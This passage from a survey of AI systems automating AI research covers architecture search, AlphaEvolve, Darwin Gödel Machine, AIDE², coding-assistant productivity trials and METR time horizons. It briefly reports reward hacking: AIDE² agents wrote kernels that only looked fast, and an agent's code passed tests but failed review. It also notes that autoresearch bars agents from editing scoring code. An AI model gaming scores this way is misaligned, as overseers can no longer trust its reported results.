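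Most of this computation went into training every design from scratch and then discarding its weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, treated every candidate as a different path through one large network. A new candidate starts with weights trained during earlier candidates' tests, so the program can test it almost at once. This cut a search to less than a day on one GPU. But the shared weights suit no candidate exactly, so a candidate's score is only a rough guide to how well it would do if trained by itself.

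Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much these searches gained from their methods for choosing designs. They instead chose designs at random from the same sets of options that other researchers had used. Random search with shared weights gave the best result yet reported for an architecture search on a standard language test, and a competitive result on photographs.

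People had probably already done most of the design work when they drew up the options. The options included only components and arrangements known to work, so even a random design was close to the best one available. Lenat had warned that a discovery program is of little use where good results are too common, and human experts seem to have brought network design to about that point. The winning networks also couldn't be used to run the next search, since a network that sorts photographs can't design networks.

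### Searching for whole algorithms

AutoML-Zero, a 2020 project by Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, removed most of the prepared options and searched over entire learning algorithms, written as short programs with three parts. One part sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one adjusts the memory using the right answer. All three began empty, and the search filled them with elementary operations such as adding two vectors or multiplying by a matrix.

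The search kept a population of these programs. At each step it picked a few at random, copied the one with the best score, and altered the copy by adding, removing or changing an instruction. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population. On small image tasks the search first found simple linear models, then a two-layer neural network with its standard training method, and then refinements such as averaging the weights over time.

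This is a striking result for a search that began with empty programs. But people had already chosen the operations, the tasks and the score. They had also decided that learning means making a prediction, comparing it with the correct answer and adjusting, one example at a time, which is a large part of what most modern methods have in common. AutoML-Zero resembles AM, which made small changes to short Lisp programs and also mostly found things that researchers already knew.

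A later Google project gave the search a better starting point. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a better optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each weight during training. They started from AdamW, the usual rule, written out as a short program. The search altered it at random and tested the versions on small models. The best program still contained a lot of clutter, and the researchers removed the statements that did nothing useful. They called what remained Lion. For each weight w, it does the following:

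c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the gradient, which shows how the error changes as the weight changes, and m is a running average of past gradients. The step size is η, λ pulls weights gently towards zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how much past gradients count. Since sign(c) is normally either +1 or −1, that part of the rule moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which keeps a second running average to scale the step separately for each weight.

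Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of one kind of image classifier by up to two percentage points, and that it did about as well as the usual optimisers or somewhat better on language tasks. Google deployed Lion in a system for its search advertisements, but AdamW remained more common for language models. Unlike most of AutoML-Zero's results, Lion was both new and useful. However, its search started from one of the best rules people already had, and people also tidied the final result.

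### AlphaEvolve and the 1% gain

Random edits are an inefficient way to improve a program because nearly all of them break it. Lenat had spent years reshaping EURISKO's rules to make such edits useful. A language model can instead propose edits that a programmer might make, because it has learned from a very large amount of human code.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, combines such a model with an evolutionary search. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then gives Google's Gemini models stored earlier versions with their scores and requests an edit. It runs and scores the edited version, and may store it for later rounds. The models supply much of the knowledge that people had to type into EURISKO. People still choose the problem, and the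 method works only if they can write the scoring program.

One of the problems was to speed up a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a low-level routine that runs directly on a chip, and this one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing it. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so an AI system slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

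These two figures imply that the kernel had taken about 5% of the training time. Running 23% faster cut the kernel's time to 1/1.23, or about 81%, of what it had been, a saving of about 19%. That saving reduced the total training time by 1%, so the kernel had taken about 1/19 of the total. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. To halve the training time, AlphaEvolve would need to find 69 improvements that each cut the remaining time by 1%.

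A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is still worth $1 million. Novikov and colleagues also reported that the search took days, whereas engineers had needed months to tune such a kernel by hand. That time saving applies to any similar routine. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple version of the same approach, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. An agent changes the code that trains a small model, tests the new version, and undoes any change that doesn't help.

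### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike an image classifier or a kernel, a coding agent can work on itself, because its scaffold is a program and it is built to edit programs. An agent that improves its scaffold might also get better at making the next improvement.

Early experiments with this idea were small. *Gödel Agent* (2024) puts the cost of 30 rounds of self-improvement across four sets of test questions at about $15. SWE-bench is a more demanding test for coding agents, made up of real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that check each fix. On a random subset of these problems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent's score rose from 17% to 53% in 2025, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

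The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with coding tests. It starts from a deliberately simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
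3. The parent makes that change to its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 test tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. If it works at all, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

About half of the new agents passed the last step. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. After nine offspring, the better agent's weight has also fallen to 0.05. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, in case they contain something useful. The best agent's own line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

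After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible engineering changes, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. Without the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest one, the score reached just 23%. When the simple starting agent made all the edits, the score reached 39%, 11 points below the full system. This gap is evidence for the recursive part of the idea, that a better coding agent makes better changes to coding agents. However, the agents could not change the step that diagnoses failures or the rules for the archive, both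 of which people had written.

A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing is the main expense. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a SWE-bench run of the same method with newer models costs about $13,000, and attributes most of that to running the benchmark.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved the diagnosis step into the code that agents can edit. On Polyglot, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which was no advantage over the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but the change helped outside coding. When predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the original typically still scored zero after 100 rounds because its diagnosis step was made for coding. The new version reached 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent built by people. Part of that gain was trivial, since the starting agent had scored zero only because its answers were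 in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, and the difference between this and the new version's score was not statistically significant. Making the diagnosis step editable thus saved people the work of adapting the system to each field. The researchers do not think they have established self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE², an agent that improves a research agent

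Skill at fixing bugs is only a stand-in for skill at AI research. The company Weco AI used research tasks directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and a score to improve. It works until it has spent a fixed amount of money on model use and computation. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system then runs the new version on a set of tasks and grades its solutions on data that the research agent never sees. It keeps the rewrite only if the average grade beats the best so far. Because every version has the same budget, a higher grade has to come from better use of the money.

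In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, and seven were good enough to keep. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The later versions scored higher than Weco's own production agent, which reached 0.749 after two years of human development. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older one, so some of the early gain only recovered lost performance. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

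The researchers then compared the agents on four sets of tasks that had played no part in the selection:

| Test | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming-contest problems (performance rating) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (average percentile) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research problems (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
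| Weather model (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four. It also clearly beat the human-built agent on the contest problems, but its lead on the research problems is within the noise. The weather result comes from a single task that each agent tried three times.

Much of the improvement came from managing information better. The starting agent included its full history of attempts in every request to the model. The final agent sent a short summary instead, which made its requests 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run. It also spread its effort over five general strategies, whereas the starting agent had always refined its best solution so far. Some of the new code had no effect. One rule was supposed to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on the test runs, they found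 that it had never changed which solution was chosen.

Grading on hidden data affected which rewrites were kept. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the scores the research agent could see, so a loop that relied on those scores would have kept them. The final agent also did less reward hacking on a separate set of tasks, where agents wrote kernels and saw only how fast each one ran by itself. A case counted as hacking if the kernel crashed inside a real training program or lost more than half of its speed advantage there. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent, and 39% for the human-built one.

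Whether this work can accelerate depends on whether a better research agent is also better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs of 50 steps, it reached an average grade of 0.780, against 0.782 with the human-built agent in charge. Three runs were too few to show which agent was the better improver, and more would have been too expensive. The result doesn't contradict the 11-point advantage in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because that comparison was with a deliberately basic agent, which is easier to beat than one with two years of engineering behind it.

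### Changing the scaffold without running the tests

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a November 2026 system that Schmidhuber helped develop. ELITE rewrites its own code without using proofs or task scores. In each generation, the agent reads its code, lists several weaknesses, and writes a separate version of itself to fix each one. Simple automatic checks confirm that the versions run. The model then reads all the versions, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them.

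On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, ELITE improved from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% from the same starting point but took almost nine times as long. The two final scores are practically equal, since one task accounts for 1.7 percentage points and they differ by less than that. Performance collapsed without the basic checks.

If an agent can do this well without trying its versions on a single task, much of the gain probably comes from knowledge of good coding agents already in the model. The compute-heavy search then adds little, which is close to what Li and Talwalkar found for network designs. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) provides further support. It compared a simple agent that kept a page of notes on its failures with three self-improvement methods that devoted 75 to 94% of their improvement effort to checking changes.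 The simple agent was at least as accurate in all four settings.

### What the model contributes

All of these agents edit the scaffold, the program around a language model, and leave the model's weights unchanged, so how much a better scaffold helps depends on the model. The gain can be large. On the contest problems, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, scored 1858 in AIDE²'s final scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting scaffold on the same budget. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%.

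In other cases the benefit nearly disappeared. On the machine-learning competitions, AIDE²'s final scaffold made no measurable difference to Claude Fable 5's results. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed a scaffold on Polyglot using one model, and that scaffold added just over one point when the researchers ran it with either of two other models. A scaffold helps when it makes up for something the model does badly, such as keeping track of a long history, so a model that already does this well gains little.

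To go further, such a system would have to change the model itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training scripts, but leave this for future work because training takes so much computation. Even if each trial model cost only $1 million to train, 80 rounds would cost $80 million, more than 3,000 times as much as their own run.

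## Language models as programming assistants, 2021 to 2026

Language models learn programming patterns from existing code, whereas people had to enter them by hand for KBEmacs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described Codex, an OpenAI model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public projects. That June, GitHub (2021), the site where many programmers keep their code, launched a preview of GitHub Copilot. This assistant was built on Codex and suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed.

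By 2026 a programmer could give an agent a bug report and get back a tested fix. The time these tools save has been hard to measure, partly because programmers estimate it poorly.

### From completing lines to fixing bugs

Codex predicted the rest of a function from its first line and a description of what it should do. Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 small problems, which they wrote by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published ones. A solution counted as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, short programs that check the output for particular inputs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt, and GPT-3, the general language model it was based on, solved none.

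With 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of them. To estimate such figures, the researchers generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of these:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If two of the 200 attempts are correct, the chance of getting at least one correct attempt is 1% when choosing one but 75% when choosing 100. A fairly weak model can therefore do well if something checks its answers. An improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. Copilot users rarely had tests ready for each suggestion, so they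 had to check the suggestions themselves.

Chat assistants, which became popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, let programmers describe a problem in ordinary language and ask for changes. To check the code, programmers still had to copy it into the project, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat.

An agent can do those steps as well. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) described an early agent that worked on real projects. At each turn, the model writes some brief reasoning and one command, a program runs the command, and the output becomes part of the model's next input. The agent might search for a function mentioned in the bug report, open the file, replace four lines, run the tests, and use the error message to correct its edit.

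SWE-agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, solved 12.5% of the 2,294 problems in SWE-bench, a set of real bug fixes later used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine. Without SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% when given the files that seemed most relevant and asked to write the whole fix in one go. The best earlier system, which also wrote each fix in one go, had solved 3.8%.

The commands available to the agent mattered too. On 300 of the problems, an agent with only the standard Linux command line solved 11%, compared with 18% for one that also had SWE-agent's own commands. Those commands showed 100 lines of a file at a time and rejected edits that broke the syntax. Agents did worse with a search tool that stepped through matches one by one, like those in text editors made for people, than with no special search tool, because they used up their budget looking at every match. Models and scaffolds improved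 quickly after that. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench went from the low single digits to nearly 100% in about two years.

A change in training also helped. Predicting code teaches a model to imitate programmers, including their mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on functions known to be correct, which raised its single-attempt score from 28.8% to 37.7%. Reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from its own attempts, using test results as the reward.

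When an agent is trained with reinforcement learning, each attempt includes every search, edit and test run. This can teach habits that are rare in public code, such as rerunning the tests after each edit, because public code mostly consists of finished programs, with little record of how anyone tracked down a bug. AI companies publish few details of these training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress on SWE-bench came from them rather than from better pre-training. The reward covers only what the tests check, and maintainers of real projects care about more than that.

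### The Copilot trial

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported an early randomised controlled trial of Copilot. In May and June 2022 the researchers, most of them from Microsoft and GitHub, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and randomly chose who could use Copilot. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. With so few people the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%.

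The task was close to ideal for a language model. Participants wrote a toy server that only had to turn a text request into the right response, without dealing with a network. The instructions fitted on one page. Participants could see the twelve tests their code had to pass, and the clock stopped at the first version that passed them all, however badly written it was. They started from a nearly empty project, so there was no old code to understand or break. Simple web servers are also common in public code, and Codex's training data probably included many. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined code quality or work on large shared projects, where professional programmers spend much of their time.

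### METR's 2025 trial

To test AI on that kind of work, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). On average, the developers had spent five years on their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

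The developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, developers could not look more productive with AI just by splitting the work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer requested.

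They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured figure comes from fitting the equation

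log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The ratio between the times with and without AI is then e^β, which came to 1.19. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to that group, and including F corrects for this.

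The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, and after doing the work they still believed AI had sped them up.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in ten-second steps to find out how the developers had spent their time. With AI, the developers wrote less code themselves and looked up less information, but they spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often.

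The researchers found some evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. It was greater on tasks that developers knew well. One developer said that AI had saved three hours on a job involving an unfamiliar tool, while another thought no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. The size of the projects was also a problem, and the AI sometimes changed unrelated code. Much of what the developers knew was not written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work.

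The AI's unreliability also took up time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and starting again by hand. The fifth explanation is that developers were too optimistic to notice the delay, so they kept using AI even though they were free to stop.

These explanations are tentative, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each. The role of inexperience is particularly unclear. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The only one then known to have more than 50 hours of practice seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the tool takes time to learn. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours of practice before the trial, and including that person's tasks reduced the gain to about zero. Some developers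 may also have accepted slower work because it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

Weak models are a less likely explanation, since the models were among the best available at the time. Misreported times don't explain the slowdown either, since screen recordings of a subset of tasks showed a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports.

METR also ran an agent by itself on a small set of the same tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Typical faults were missing documentation and tests, and a reward based only on existing tests does nothing to prevent these faults.

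The trial was well designed, but its sample was small and unusual. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been slight. All the projects were mature, with strict standards, and METR had asked for tasks of no more than two hours. People who relied heavily on AI may have avoided a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Becker and colleagues point out that the result is compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. AI research involves both kinds of programming. A short script for a single experiment is probably closer to the Copilot task, while the software a laboratory uses for its largest training runs is more like METR's projects.

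The result is also out of date as a description of current AI. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the strongest model in regular use. According to Anthropic, that model could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

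METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, which were again randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. By this time many of the developers used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name). Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (confidence interval 15% less to 9% more).

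METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and in surveys 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One gave the example of a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI but 20 without it. The whole list takes 20 hours with AI and 56 without, so AI saves 64% of the time. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no effect. But 64% overstates the benefit if the developer would not have done the two long tasks without AI.

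The trial had other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. It considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but keen AI users would then be even less likely to join.

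METR concluded that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the results more strongly, as evidence of "material acceleration". The raw numbers alone don't establish this, since both confidence intervals include zero, but combined with the reasons people gave for not taking part, they make a speed-up likely. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speed-up in the data at about 6%, rising to 20% under assumptions about the missing people and tasks that deliberately favour large gains.

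Companies can avoid this problem by observing people who choose their own tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026 and counted their merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted. Engineers who adopted the agents merged 24% more than the study estimated they would have without them, based on engineers who never tried the agents. The gain lasted all four months and came on top of older AI tools that Microsoft's engineers already had.

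The study has the opposite weakness to METR's. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who started early may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison doesn't account for. Pull requests also vary greatly in size. The study's authors work for a company that sells such tools. Results elsewhere vary widely. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which 25% of organisations had at least doubled their productivity and 30% had become less productive.

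### Feeling faster, writing more code and getting more done

People can overestimate or underestimate their own speed. Participants in the Copilot trial estimated that the tool made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain, while METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had not. Self-reports are still the easiest evidence to collect. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

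METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

Lines of code are easy to count, but AI changes how many lines people write for a given job. In the 2025 trial, developers were slower when they could use AI, yet they wrote 47% more code relative to the task's expected length. The difference in code could be due to chance, but an increase would be expected because AI code is often wordy. Line counts also include code that people write only because AI makes it easy. An example from METR's note on uplift is a tool that diagrams the dependencies between all the tasks in a project.

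The time saved on a task is a better measure, but it depends on which tasks one counts. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours of an eight-hour day on documents, which take an hour each, and four hours on pull requests, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer still divides the day equally, and now produces four documents and four pull requests a day instead of four documents and 0.8 of a pull request.

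- The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, so on the old tasks the engineer is 67% more productive.
- The new day's work would once have taken 24 hours, so on the new tasks the gain is 200%.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain in value is 124%.

The gain in value lies between the other two figures if people choose their tasks sensibly. Asking how long this week's work would have taken without AI gives the highest of the three. The gap between the figures widens as the speed-up on one kind of task grows.

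None of these figures includes problems that appear later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group's advantage largely disappeared. The students had a single short project and an older model, GPT-4.1, so the effect may differ in size for professionals. But a researcher who misunderstands the code behind an experiment may also misread its result.

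Even a perfect measure of programming productivity would not measure research progress. The developers in METR's trials worked on tasks that someone already wanted done, and finishing one was useful in itself, whereas an experiment is useful only for what researchers learn from it. A researcher who codes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the compute to run it, or find that the question was not worth asking.

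## Research tasks that can be scored automatically, 2024 to 2026

Some research tasks can be scored with a single number that a computer calculates, such as how well a small model predicts text after five minutes of training. An agent working on such a task can form a hypothesis, run the experiment and learn the result without waiting for a person to judge its work. The score also lets people compare agents with human researchers on the same task, so much of the firmest evidence about agents doing research comes from these tasks.

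### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released autoresearch in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). It gives an agent a small, working program for training a language model on one GPU, and the agent experiments with it overnight. The agent edits the training script, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night.

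The score is the number of bits the model needs for each byte of text that it did not train on:

bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ pᵢ

Here B is the length of the text in bytes (one per letter in plain English), and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th piece of text before seeing it. If the model assigns a probability of 1/16 to a four-letter word that does come next, the word takes 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Better predictions take fewer bits. The score is per byte so that models that split text differently can be compared fairly. Models that use longer pieces make fewer but harder predictions, so a score per piece would put them at a disadvantage.

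The time limit matters as much as the score. A larger network usually learns more from each example but gets through fewer examples in five minutes, so the agent has to find changes that improve learning enough to make up for any slowdown. But the best design for five minutes on one GPU may not be the best for several weeks on thousands of them.

The agent may not edit the file that prepares the data or the code that calculates the score, since changing the scoring code would be the quickest way to get a better score. A person writes the agent's instructions in a text file, and Karpathy considers improving those instructions the human part of the job.

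The loop resembles Zoph and Le's search for network designs, which needed about 12,800 runs. A language model can make progress in a hundred runs because its training data covers most of the usual tricks for training networks, and it can use the error message when a run crashes.

Human researchers also carry lessons from one project to the next, while agents usually start each task afresh. Qin and colleagues tested whether a memory of earlier tasks helps. They ran five agents on series of related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes per task, and compared agents that kept their files and history with agents that started over each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Experience helped agents find good solutions sooner, but with a score to guide their search,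 agents without it mostly caught up.

### Agents and people with the same budget

In 2024 METR gave human experts and AI agents the same set of machine-learning research tasks, called RE-Bench, with the same time limits. The agents did better than the experts under short time limits but worse under long ones. An agent can write and test a program in minutes, so it has results before a person has properly understood the problem. But the people improved more with each extra hour, probably because they learned more from what had failed. Feedback also helped the agents. In one evaluation METR found a model's work impressive on the RE-Bench tasks that show the model its true score as it works.

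That is no longer true for tasks of this size. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

Agents have found it harder to improve something that people have already spent a long time improving. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. In July 2026, METR used this contest to compare the cost of progress by people and by agents, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. From interviews with two leading contributors and a separate estimate by an AI model, METR worked out that people needed about 16 hours for each further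 1% of speed, with most of that time going into ideas that did not work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on computation and running costs. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that a person would have gained about 4% for the same money. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and its estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than a person for the same money. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were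 not very original.

Anthropic has run a similar test on its own models with a much less polished program. It gives a model the code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Anthropic's best model made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 its best model made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

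Anthropic warns against reading the multiple literally. One reason for caution is that a large rise in the multiple can save little time. If the original program took 52 minutes, the skilled person's version would take 13 and the 2026 model's would take one. Going from two minutes to one doubles the multiple, from 26 to 52, but saves only one of the original 52 minutes. The multiple also depends on how inefficient the original program was. A person could make this one four times faster within a day, whereas two days' work on the speedrun yielded a 1% gain. The person also stopped after eight hours at most, so the test doesn't show how much faster people could have made the program with more time. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative than the 52 by itself, because the task stayed the same while the models changed.

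### How METR measures time horizons

A speed-up of 52 times and a score in bits per byte can't be compared directly because they have different units. METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses the time each task takes a person as a common unit. The tasks come from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and a set of short software problems, and nearly all of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

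An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. The agent then has a 92% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a three-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. If a user needs the agent to succeed four times out of five, the useful horizon is 3 hours rather than 12.

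The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not the agent, which is usually several times faster. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also notes that the people it timed were new to the task. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

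| Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 50 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Best public models (November 2026, harder tasks) | up to 27 hours |

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. At that point, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. At that pace, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report a horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, but the change of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

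### Why the measurement is getting harder

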